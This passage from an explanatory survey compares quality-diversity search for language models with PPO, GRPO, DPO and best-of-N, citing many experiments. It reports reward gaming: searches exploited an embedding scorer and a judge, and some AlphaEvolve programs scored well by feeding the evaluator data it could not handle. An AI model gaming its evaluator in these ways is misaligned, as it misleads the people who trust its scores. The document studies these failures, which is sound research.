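The human QD score is the sum of the average ratings in the categories that the readers recognised, divided by 15, the highest possible total. For example, average ratings of 4, 4 and 3.5 give 0.767. The table averages the results for opinions, story genres and story endings.

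| Method | Examples in the prompt | Human QD score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Three hand-written texts | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Shuffled prompt | The same three in random order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Random search | Any earlier texts | 0.606 | 3.30 |
| Quality-only search | The 100 highest-scoring texts | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| QDAIF | Elites from the archive | 0.772 | 3.90 |

QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt is far too small to be meaningful with 15 texts per method. The fixed prompt scored much higher on opinions (1.000 against 0.617), while QDAIF scored higher on story genres (0.767 against 0.650) and endings (0.933 against 0.650). The human score has only three categories, so it does not measure whether a method fills all 20 cells. QDAIF may still be the better choice for someone who wants many shades of opinion, but this study did not test that.

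The judge was about as reliable as a person at sorting texts. It chose the same category as a reader 73% of the time, the same rate at which two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed on a category, the judge matched them 82% of the time, or 95% when that category was not the neutral one.

Its quality scores rose with human ratings over most of the range, but the correlation disappeared between 0.995 and 1. The longer the search runs, the more of its elites are likely to fall in this range. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the judge rated highly and people did not.

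### Exploiting the judge

An appendix to the same paper reports a test of a scorer that uses embeddings and takes less compute. It scored each opinion by how close its embedding was to that of a short description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search quickly exploited this measure, and the highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to the description. Readers gave the texts from four versions of this search average ratings between 1.3 and 2.3. When the prompted judge did the scoring, readers gave texts from the same four versions average ratings between 1.7 and 4.3, and each version did better than it had with embeddings. Each rating covers only five texts, but the difference is easy to explain, because a text can get a high similarity score by repeating the description, which takes no skill at writing opinions.

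The prompted judge also had weaknesses. In one comparison, when the researchers started the search without hand-written examples, the QD scores were similar to those of ordinary runs, but the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Some opinions repeated fragments of the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece".

The judge's ratings also failed to reflect an improvement in the stories. When the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter generator with models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, the average human rating rose from 3.43 to 3.60 and then 4.03. The QD score did not rise with model size, and the largest model's score levelled off below the others', so anyone choosing by QD score alone would have rejected the generator whose stories people rated highest.

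### Poems and sorting programs

For poetry, the researchers used GPT-4 to write poems, sort them and rate them from 1 to 10. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones, so the highest possible QD score was 250. Each method produced 200 poems per run, with three runs. QDAIF, which used GPT-4 to rewrite a poem from the archive in a different genre and tone, had an average QD score of 130. Rewriting the same starting poem every time scored 99, and requesting poems without naming a genre or tone scored 76.

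Most of the difference probably comes from the number of cells filled. If a typical elite scored 8 or 9, a total of 130 means about 15 filled cells and a total of 76 about nine.

The simpler method of asking GPT-4 directly for a high-quality poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone did even better, easily filling all 25 cells. QDAIF matched this only after the researchers changed it to name a target genre and tone too. This supports Mouret and Clune's remark that evolution is unnecessary when someone can move directly between cells. With an older version of GPT-4, asking directly left more cells empty, and guided evolution did better.

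Rewriting is still useful to someone who starts with a draft, because the new poems kept images from the starting haiku, such as its green fields and rain, as they changed genre.

GPT-4's sorting was also imperfect, which can make an archive look fuller than it is. For example, it classed a three-line poem as a romantic sonnet and rated it 7 out of 10.

A small programming test shows how much measured diversity depends on the choice of descriptors. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to a sorting problem with QDAIF and 100 by answering the same request repeatedly. The archive's descriptors were how readable a program was and whether it saved time or memory. QDAIF had a QD score of 47 out of 90, compared with 43 for repeated requests, and each method filled six of the nine cells. But 53% of QDAIF's programs used an algorithm other than bubble sort, the most common one, compared with 5% of the others.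 The descriptors did not capture most of this variety. In tests, 77 of QDAIF's programs and 78 of the others worked.

### Mapping what a reward model prefers

An archive can also help developers inspect a reward model. In a hackathon project that EleutherAI described in November 2023, Will Beddow, Matthew Bernstein and Chase Blagden replaced QDAIF's judge with a reward model trained on human preferences. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and rewrote poems for 2,500 iterations. The resulting map showed the highest reward found for each combination of genre and tone. Sonnets had the lowest rewards of any genre, and reflective poems had the lowest of any tone.

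The map suggests that a developer who used this reward model to choose among poems of every genre would rarely get a sonnet. Best-of-N does not produce such a map. Even if someone kept and sorted the rejected samples, they would include few or no examples of the kinds of text that the language model rarely writes.

The project was small, and each value in its map is only a lower bound on the highest score the reward model would give that kind of poem, because a higher-scoring one might exist. Sonnets may have low values because the reward model underrates them or because the Llama model writes them badly. Using the same reward model to score sonnets written by skilled poets would help distinguish these explanations.

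Researchers have also used MAP-Elites archives in safety testing, to find many different kinds of input that make a model behave badly.

### Evolving a prompt that contains no words

QDAIF produces new texts by showing the generator old ones. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) introduces QD-LLM, which instead evolves part of the generator's input. A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. QD-LLM adds eight extra embeddings, about 32,000 numbers in all, that need not match any real word. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes without changing its weights. The archive stores each text with the embeddings that produced it, so the search can later alter or combine those embeddings.

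The researchers ran QD-LLM 30 times on programming and creative writing tasks, with 500 evaluations per run. They compared it with QDAIF and with a version of best-of-20 that also favours variety.

| Method | QD score, programming | Cells filled, programming | QD score, writing | Cells filled, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 with variety | 16.4 | 24% | 40.1 | 31% |
| QDAIF | 18.6 | 28% | 44.8 | 37% |
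| QD-LLM | 26.3 | 41% | 63.3 | 52% |

Without the evolved embeddings, the system still scored 22.1 on programming, so nearly half of its lead over QDAIF came from other components. The system's descriptors combine text embeddings with hand-picked features, such as program length and complexity for code, and sentiment and readability for writing. Removing the hand-picked features lowered the score to 21.4, and using only those features lowered it to 19.2. The choice of descriptors thus mattered about as much as the new way of generating variety.

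The system also guards against lucky scores by comparing texts on the median of several evaluations and regularly re-evaluating a tenth of its elites. GPT-4 judged the creative writing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with 300 human annotations.

Two further comparisons of QD-LLM and QDAIF did not depend on the QD score. For each function, solutions from QD-LLM's archives exposed an average of 4.2 unusual cases that a test should cover, compared with 3.1 for QDAIF's. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 500 of QD-LLM's solutions solved 68.2% of held-out programming problems, compared with 63.0% after training on QDAIF's. Both results suggest that the extra variety was useful.

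Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile, however. A program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if not, so a QD score of 26.3 should mean about 26 cells with a working program. But 41% of the 1,024 cells are filled, or about 420, so nearly all the stored programs would be failures unless the score is on some other scale. Also, about a third of the steps use a mutation that requires nine model calls, which should bring a run to roughly 2,000 calls, but Guo and colleagues report 590. If the true number is nearer 2,000, the method was not compared with others at an equal budget.

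### Mixing models

Each language model tends to produce certain kinds of solution and may never produce others, however often it tries. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tests whether several models fill an archive better than one. The task is Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A simulator scores the programs by how long they survive. The descriptors are how much memory a program touches and the product of its length and lifespan.

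GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ran their own search. After each round they exchanged their best programs, which the other searches used as opponents and could add to empty cells in their own archives. The four searches used a total of 248 calls per round, compared with 250 for one model working alone.

The merged final archives of four searches using a mix of models covered 80.6% of the cells, compared with 63.0% for a single model working alone and 59.0% for four copies of the same model. Adding parallel searches widened coverage only when the models differed. Programs that arrived from other searches also landed in empty cells more often when the models were mixed (42% to 48%) than when all four were the same (9% to 35%).

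The evidence on quality is less clear. In a table, the mixed group has a QD score of 45.9, compared with 29.9 for the identical models and 20.5 for one model. But according to the caption of a graph of the same scores, the identical models had the highest QD score to the end. The scores also depend on the opponents, which differed between the groups.

Donaghy and Rastogi therefore ran a more independent test against programs written by people. The best program from the mixed group's Sonnet search won or drew against 85% of them, compared with 82.5% for four copies of Sonnet and 77.5% for Sonnet alone. The mixed group also did better for the other three models, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It is unknown whether mixing models helps as much with prose.

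### Recommendations without a grid

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies to acquire or papers to read, and a language model writes a reason for each recommendation. The system uses a judge instead of fixed descriptors to decide which entries to keep in its archive. The judge compares each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the archive, and the system adds the candidate if the judge considers it new. Otherwise, the system adds it only if the judge prefers it to its nearest neighbour.

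The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the reasons and a GPT-5.6 model to judge them, because models tend to rate their own writing higher. The researchers ran each setting with five seeds, using 1,000 evaluations per run. They compared the full system with two simpler versions that picked items at random. One wrote each reason from scratch, and the other showed the writer three earlier entries to build on. The full system added a learning rule that favours promising items unlike those already in the archive.

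For companies that Disney might acquire, average quality on a ten-point scale rose from 2.40 to 2.51 when the writer was shown earlier entries, and to 2.91 with the learning rule. The number of entries in the archive rose from 85 to 135 and 214, respectively. Across the six main settings with an AI judge, showing earlier entries raised average quality in four and lowered it in two. The learning rule, which chooses what to write about, helped more consistently, raising average quality in five settings and leaving it unchanged in the sixth. All three versions kept an archive, so the comparison does not show whether the archive itself improved the results.

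Quality and archive size kept increasing during the runs, but the archives' semantic diversity (the average distance between the embeddings of two entries) changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. Ishida and colleagues suggest that later entries were new ideas within the range the archive already covered. A full run cost between \$13 and \$62, and a user who mainly wants a wide range of options might stop much earlier, for about a tenth of that cost.

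The judge that scored the recommendations also guided the search, and the final quality figures are averages of the scores it gave during the search. In one domain, the researchers instead used a real reader's ratings of children's books. The three versions got similar average ratings in that domain, between 4.12 and 4.19 out of 5 in the main runs. This is only a limited test of the written reasons, because a better reason cannot change a rating the reader has already given.

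### Evolving problems to train on

For DéjàQ, Röpke and colleagues built an archive of mathematics problems to use as training data, so the test is whether a model trained on the problems improves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used the same model to rewrite the problems during training. It could change a problem's setting, add irrelevant details or alter the mathematics.

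All three kinds of rewriting together raised accuracy from 88.0% to 94.1% on school problems like those in the original dataset, and from 77.4% to 83.7% on a harder version with an extra clause. On MATH-500, a set of more advanced problems, the increase from 68.0% to 69.6% was well within the margin of error.

Ordinary training on the original problems lowered accuracy on all three tests, to 85.4%, 63.4% and 62.6%. Training with an archive that selected problems of the right difficulty but could not rewrite them also lowered accuracy on all three, so the new problems mattered more than the selection. Part of DéjàQ's advantage over ordinary training comes from avoiding this loss of accuracy.

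The improvement came despite many flawed problems. In simulated searches with the original model, 22% of the problems were flawed when the model changed only the setting, and 44% when it used all three kinds of rewriting. With the trained models, both figures were about 36%. During training, a program checked the model's answers against stored answers, which may be wrong for flawed problems. The researchers again chose the archive's categories by hand, and these do not describe how problems differ mathematically.

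### When a program can check the score

Archive search has been most successful at finding new results where a program can measure what the user wants. FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, evolved programs for problems in mathematics. *CodeEvolve* (2025) credits FunSearch and a similar system, Evolution of Heuristics, with showing that a language model and an evolutionary algorithm could together beat human baselines. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in June 2025 and can evolve code for a wide range of tasks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several later systems, including two from early 2026 that write fast code for graphics processors.

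An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, only the highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database. To preserve variety, the system can keep separate populations or use MAP-Elites with descriptors such as program length and complexity.

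In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve is mostly used to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object. The language model takes a lot of compute to run, but a good search program can then try a great many candidates with little compute.

The Zarankiewicz problem shows what an exact score changes. It asks how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a smaller block, made by choosing some rows and columns, that is all ones. In a three-by-three grid with no two-by-two block of ones, the most is six:

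$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A program can confirm that this grid is valid by checking all nine two-by-two blocks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a system modelled on AlphaEvolve to find larger grids that improve on known bounds. A valid grid with more ones than any known before proves a better lower bound, whatever program found it.

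A judge score of 0.999 doesn't prove that a story is good, since the judge may be wrong. With an exact evaluator, no elite can keep its place in the archive through a lucky score. The same score can safely guide the search and grade the result, because anyone can repeat the check. More search can then raise the best true score but never lower it, which makes a large budget easier to justify. Someone who wants a record-breaking grid needs only one, so variety and the hand-picked descriptors that define it matter only if they help the search find that grid.

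These advantages depend on the evaluator measuring what the user intended. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got high scores without solving the problem, for example by returning a type of data the evaluator wasn't designed to handle. Users can often fix this by adding a check and rerunning the search. When a judge overrates a story, there may be no check to add, and a human reader has to find the mistake.

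## How do these methods compare with PPO in quality and diversity?

Neither PPO nor best-of-N has consistently outperformed the other in direct comparisons, and no published experiment seems to compare quality-diversity search with PPO under the same reward and budget. A clearer difference is that reinforcement learning can carry an improvement from one prompt to another, which selection cannot do. Reinforcement learning also often makes the model's answers less varied.

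### How PPO trains a language model

PPO starts from a copy of the reference model and repeats five steps:

1. Have the current model write responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the KL penalty. Each token costs $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model.
4. Estimate the *advantage* of each token: how much better the response turned out than expected at that point.
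5. Adjust the weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

The reward model gives a single score to a whole response, so PPO needs some way to share the credit among its tokens. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward an unfinished response will still earn. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token, which is the KL charge plus, at the last token, the reward model's score. The usual estimate of the advantage is

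$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big(r_{t+k} + V_{t+k+1} - V_{t+k}\big).$$

Each bracket measures how much one token changed the expected total, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later tokens. Suppose the value model predicts a total of 1.0 for a rain poem before the first word and 1.4 after the language model writes "Grey". With $\lambda = 0$, and ignoring the KL penalty, that word has an advantage of 0.4.

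The update in step 5 maximises the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the batch and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. If "Grey" had a probability of 10% and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 12%. For a word with a negative advantage, it stops improving below 8%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the changes compound. Ten batches that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by about six.

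PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own weights because sharing them with the language model led to lower rewards. Four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, not counting the extra memory that training needs. The team's largest PPO run took about 320 GPU-days.

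Best-of-N has one setting, while PPO has many: $\beta$, $\epsilon$, $\lambda$, the batch size, the number of passes over each batch, the learning rates and the stopping point. *GRAM* (2025), a study of reward models, ran PPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the language model and half that for the value model, and trained only the value model for the first 30 steps.

### What has replaced PPO

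Much recent work uses simpler methods. DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling. It relies on the equation from the first section that expresses the reward through the optimal policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. When two responses answer the same prompt, $\log Z$ cancels, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the language model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

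According to *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the most common choice for checkable rewards. GRPO samples responses from the model, as PPO does, but has no value model. It draws several responses to each prompt and sets the advantage of each to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

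Chaudhry's GRPO runs also had no KL penalty and made only one update per batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is then exactly 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect and little of the original PPO method remains. Liu and colleagues still describe PPO as an important baseline in open-source work, but most direct tests of PPO against best-of-N date from 2020 to 2023. Newer comparisons with best-of-N usually use GRPO or DPO instead.

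### Direct tests against PPO

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, raising $N$ increased the average reward under best-of-N, as did lowering $\beta$ under PPO. At the same average reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality, though the researchers published no figures for this comparison, and PPO had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. PPO used less compute per summary. People preferred single summaries from a PPO-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had not been trained with a reward.

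*WebGPT* (2021) found a clearer advantage for best-of-N over PPO. Both methods started from a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to browse the web by imitating people. Compared with that model's answers, people preferred best-of-64's answers 68% of the time and the PPO-trained model's answers 58% of the time. Best-of-64 used far more computation per answer, and its attempts could visit different websites, so the reward model could select among answers based on different sources. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-N, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit.

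Best-of-N on top of the PPO-trained model did little better than best-of-N alone. One likely reason is that PPO had made the answers less varied, so extra attempts added less. The 68% is far below the 98.5% that best-of-64 can reach by the reward model's scores, partly because people disagree with one another as well as with the reward model.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the opposite order. Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had been fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions. Each then learned from preferences on another 10,000. The table gives win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 test instructions. Models in the simulated column were trained and judged with simulated preferences, and those in the last column with human preferences. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the responses that best-of-N selects.

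| Method | Responses generated per answer | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 1 | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 1 | 46.8% | Not tested |
| PPO | 1 | 46.8% | 55.1% |

When people judged the answers, PPO's win rate was 4.4 points higher than best-of-1,024's. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. But PPO did at least as well with one generation per answer as best-of-N did with 1,024.

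Which method did better depended on how noisy the preferences were. The simulation normally used 13 different AI judges and reversed a quarter of their choices during training, to imitate human inconsistency. When the researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt instead, overoptimization disappeared and best-of-1,024 far outperformed PPO. With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. A reward model trained on inconsistent choices may therefore not be reliable enough to choose among 1,024 samples, and best-of-N might have matched PPO with a smaller $N$. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, PPO's true reward peaked somewhat higher than best-of-N's, which fits the AlpacaFarm result better than the WebGPT one.

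### Sampling against a preference-tuned model

Best-of-N is a weak representative of selection when the reward model is unreliable and $N$ is large. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, tested an alternative called QAlign, which aims to sample from the tilted distribution for one prompt at a time. It starts with an ordinary response and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response and keep the text before it.
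2. Have the model write a new ending from there.
3. Accept the new version with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}\, \frac{\text{length}_{\text{old}}}{\text{length}_{\text{new}}}\right),$$
and otherwise keep the old one.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the broader tests, the method accepts a rewrite of equal length that scores half a point lower 37% of the time. As with soft best-of-N, more computation does not keep raising the score, because over many steps the responses follow the tilted distribution. The method needs no token probabilities, because they cancel in the acceptance rule. After sampling, it returns the most common answer in the collection or, for open-ended writing, the response most similar to the others.

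Faria and Smith applied QAlign to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and compared the results with those of a version trained with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs. Each method generated 1,024 responses per question. The figures are percentages correct on two sets of mathematics problems and on tests of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following instructions (IFEval).

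| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,024 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model with majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign has the highest average score, but most of its lead over the DPO model comes from TruthfulQA, and it is slightly behind on three of the five tests. This suggests that sampling matched preference training here, using about a thousand generations per question. The DPO model benefits from its training even when it answers only once. The comparison does not show how PPO would have performed.

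Best-of-1,024 did much worse than a majority vote that didn't use the reward model. With a reward model trained on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N did better and at first beat QAlign, but then its accuracy began to fall. The poor result in the table is therefore due as much to a general reward model and a badly chosen $N$ as to best-of-N itself.

### Search and reinforcement learning on the same budget

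*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a three-way test. To find one record-breaking solution to each problem, its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on that problem alone, in 50 rounds of 512 attempts. Best-of-N and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, each had the same total of 25,600 attempts, using the same open model from OpenAI. A program scored every attempt. Three of the tasks below are bounds on mathematical constants and two measure how well a program removes noise from gene-activity data.

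| Task | Better | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Denoising, blood cells | Higher | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, mouse lung cells | Higher | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

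TTT-Discover came first on all five tasks, and OpenEvolve beat best-of-N on four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, whose prompts grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before finishing. A typical TTT-Discover run cost about \$500, which is reasonable for finding a new mathematical bound but too expensive for an ordinary request such as a poem about rain.

TTT-Discover is also part search. It stores earlier solutions and picks some of them as starting points for new attempts, favouring high scores but making sure that neglected ones get a turn. Its training objective differs from PPO's too. Instead of the average reward, it maximises

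$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{cR}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $c$ sets how strongly the best attempts count. Training then weights each attempt in proportion to $e^{cR}$, as the tilted distribution does. This suits the search for a record because, as with best-of-N, an occasional superb attempt matters more than a good average.

Another experiment separated these ingredients. The task was to write a fast GPU program for an operation used to predict protein structures. The fastest program by a human competitor took 1,371 microseconds.

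| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training (best-of-25,600) | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Favours the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without stored solutions, was barely better than best-of-N. Starting from stored solutions cut the runtime by more than 60% without any training, and training for the best attempts then cut it by another 42%. These results cover one task, and small differences between runs mean little, but the large differences suggest that search and training work best together. *CURIO* (2026), another study of automated discovery, also calls them complementary.

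This still does not test quality-diversity search against PPO, because the training algorithm is not PPO and the store of solutions has no cells or descriptors. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) includes evolutionary search by a language model and an older form of reinforcement learning as baselines on the same three tasks, but it also lacks PPO and an archive with descriptors. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares methods that leave the model unchanged, building up from best-of-N to OpenEvolve-style search at a fixed number of generations. The evolutionary version was competitive but not the best on every task.

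### What training can do that selection cannot

Best-of-N makes a response at most $N$ times as likely, a limit that doesn't apply to training. In the earlier example, three features each improve a rain poem, but only one poem in a million has all three. If each feature raises the reward on its own, PPO can make each one more common separately. Once each appears in half of the poems, one poem in eight has all three.

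PPO can learn to combine features step by step only if poems with some of the features earn partial reward. If only poems with all three are rewarded, the model has to produce one by chance before it can learn from it. GRPO with groups of eight has the same difficulty. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain a right answer, and the model learns nothing from the rest. MAP-Elites can also combine features step by step, but its discoveries stay in the archive, whereas a trained model can use what it learned on the next prompt.

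Chaudhry measured this kind of transfer on problems in which a model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers and then, for example, counts or adds up the results. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 100 easy problems raised its accuracy on hard test problems from 29.0% to 40.7%. Training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty instead raised it to 58.0%. Running best-of-N on the training problems would not have changed accuracy on the test problems. Stiennon and colleagues found that transfer also occurs between tasks. Their model, trained with PPO on Reddit posts, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

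Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's gain comes from the algorithm or just from the data by comparing GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples, the simple form of distillation described earlier. Both methods drew 19,200 solutions to the same 100 problems, but fine-tuning got 27 tuning runs while GRPO used one fixed recipe. Accuracy on the test problems started at 67.3%. Fine-tuning left it between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training problems, and GRPO raised it to between 74.3% and 78.8%.

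In one of these comparisons, which used only problems the model could sometimes solve, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Repeating the fine-tuning three times, with new samples from the updated model, recovered 3.2 of those points. Part of GRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's latest attempts. Another part probably comes from training on wrong answers, which the fine-tuning discards. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model.

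A trained model also doesn't need a scorer when it is used. A program could check Chaudhry's training problems because it had the answers, but a user with a new problem usually has no such program. If they do have one, selection can do better than training. The untrained model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so best-of-64 with a perfect checker would score 98%. GRPO's best average for a single answer was 78.8%, measured on the full set of 300 problems.

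### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

The same test is relevant to a dispute about what reinforcement learning on checkable rewards adds. With 64 attempts, the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7% of the problems, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 98%. But training raised accuracy on a single randomly sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in mathematics in 2025 and concluded that this training concentrates a model's existing abilities instead of adding new ones.

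Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 22.5% to 47.5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 98% to 50%.

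Jiao and colleagues study what concentration alone can achieve in theory, using the model's own confidence as the training reward so that no information comes from outside. Under their version of this reward, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1 and rescaled to sum to 1. With a power of 2, responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 end up at 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. Accuracy rises when the model's most probable answer is right and falls when it is wrong. Soft best-of-N can approach the same distribution without training if it scores responses by the model's log-probability and draws enough samples.

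Some of the measured gain may not come from better reasoning. When Chaudhry rewarded the model only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, its accuracy with random sampling rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, which is more than half of GRPO's improvement. But its accuracy fell slightly when it always chose the most likely token, while GRPO's rose by 7 to 12 points, so formatting does not explain all of GRPO's gain.

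The main reply is that short training runs understate what reinforcement learning can do. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. Chaudhry's runs lasted 300 steps, on a task where the original model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, so they could hardly have shown a new ability.

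Success over many attempts is also an imperfect measure of ability. When the answer is a small whole number, some of the 64 attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. A language model also gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the line between a new ability and a very rare one is partly a matter of definition. Turning a one-in-a-trillion answer into the usual one takes about 27 nats of KL divergence. Training can move a model that far, but best-of-N would need about a trillion samples to find the answer, so it would be new to anyone with an ordinary budget.

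The GPU experiment supports both sides. Reinforcement learning alone found almost nothing that wasn't already among 25,600 samples, which fits Yue and colleagues' view. But reinforcement learning combined with stored solutions produced a program more than four times as fast as the best of those samples.

### What happens to variety

Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF produced much less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning but generalised better to unfamiliar inputs. The loss of variety is partly a result of the objective itself. If haikus score a little higher than limericks, the tilted distribution raises the probability of haikus relative to limericks, and this effect grows as $\beta$ falls.

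The exact optimum, though, preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers, because the tilted distribution multiplies responses with the same reward by the same factor. If a model writes three correct solutions of one kind for every one of another, the ratio stays three to one. Real training often doesn't preserve this ratio. Without a KL penalty, as in Chaudhry's runs, a model that gives only correct answers earns full reward even if it always uses the same approach. Whichever approach happens to succeed more often in early batches can then crowd out the others.

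Best-of-N also narrows the answers to a given prompt. Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 different rain poems with equal probability. Best-of-16 then has the same entropy, a standard measure of variety, as an equal choice among about 160 poems, and best-of-64 as an equal choice among about 42. In this example, every policy loses as much entropy as it gains in KL divergence from the reference model. If PPO diverges further from the reference model than best-of-N for the same reward, as Stiennon and colleagues found, it also loses more variety. Real models don't give every answer equal probability, so their entropy loss matches KL divergence less closely.

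The loss of diversity is easier to undo with best-of-N than with PPO, because best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. A user who wants more variety can lower $N$ or look through the rejected samples. PPO changes the weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the narrower range of outputs. With a pass-or-fail score and random tie-breaking, best-of-N also keeps the model's original ratio between different kinds of correct answer.

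An archive preserves variety only along its descriptors. Nine rain poems may cover every combination of form and tone and still all begin with grey clouds. Each cell keeps a single poem, so the search discards any variety within a cell. In the earlier test with sorting programs, the descriptors missed most of the differences between algorithms.

### Rewarding and replaying variety

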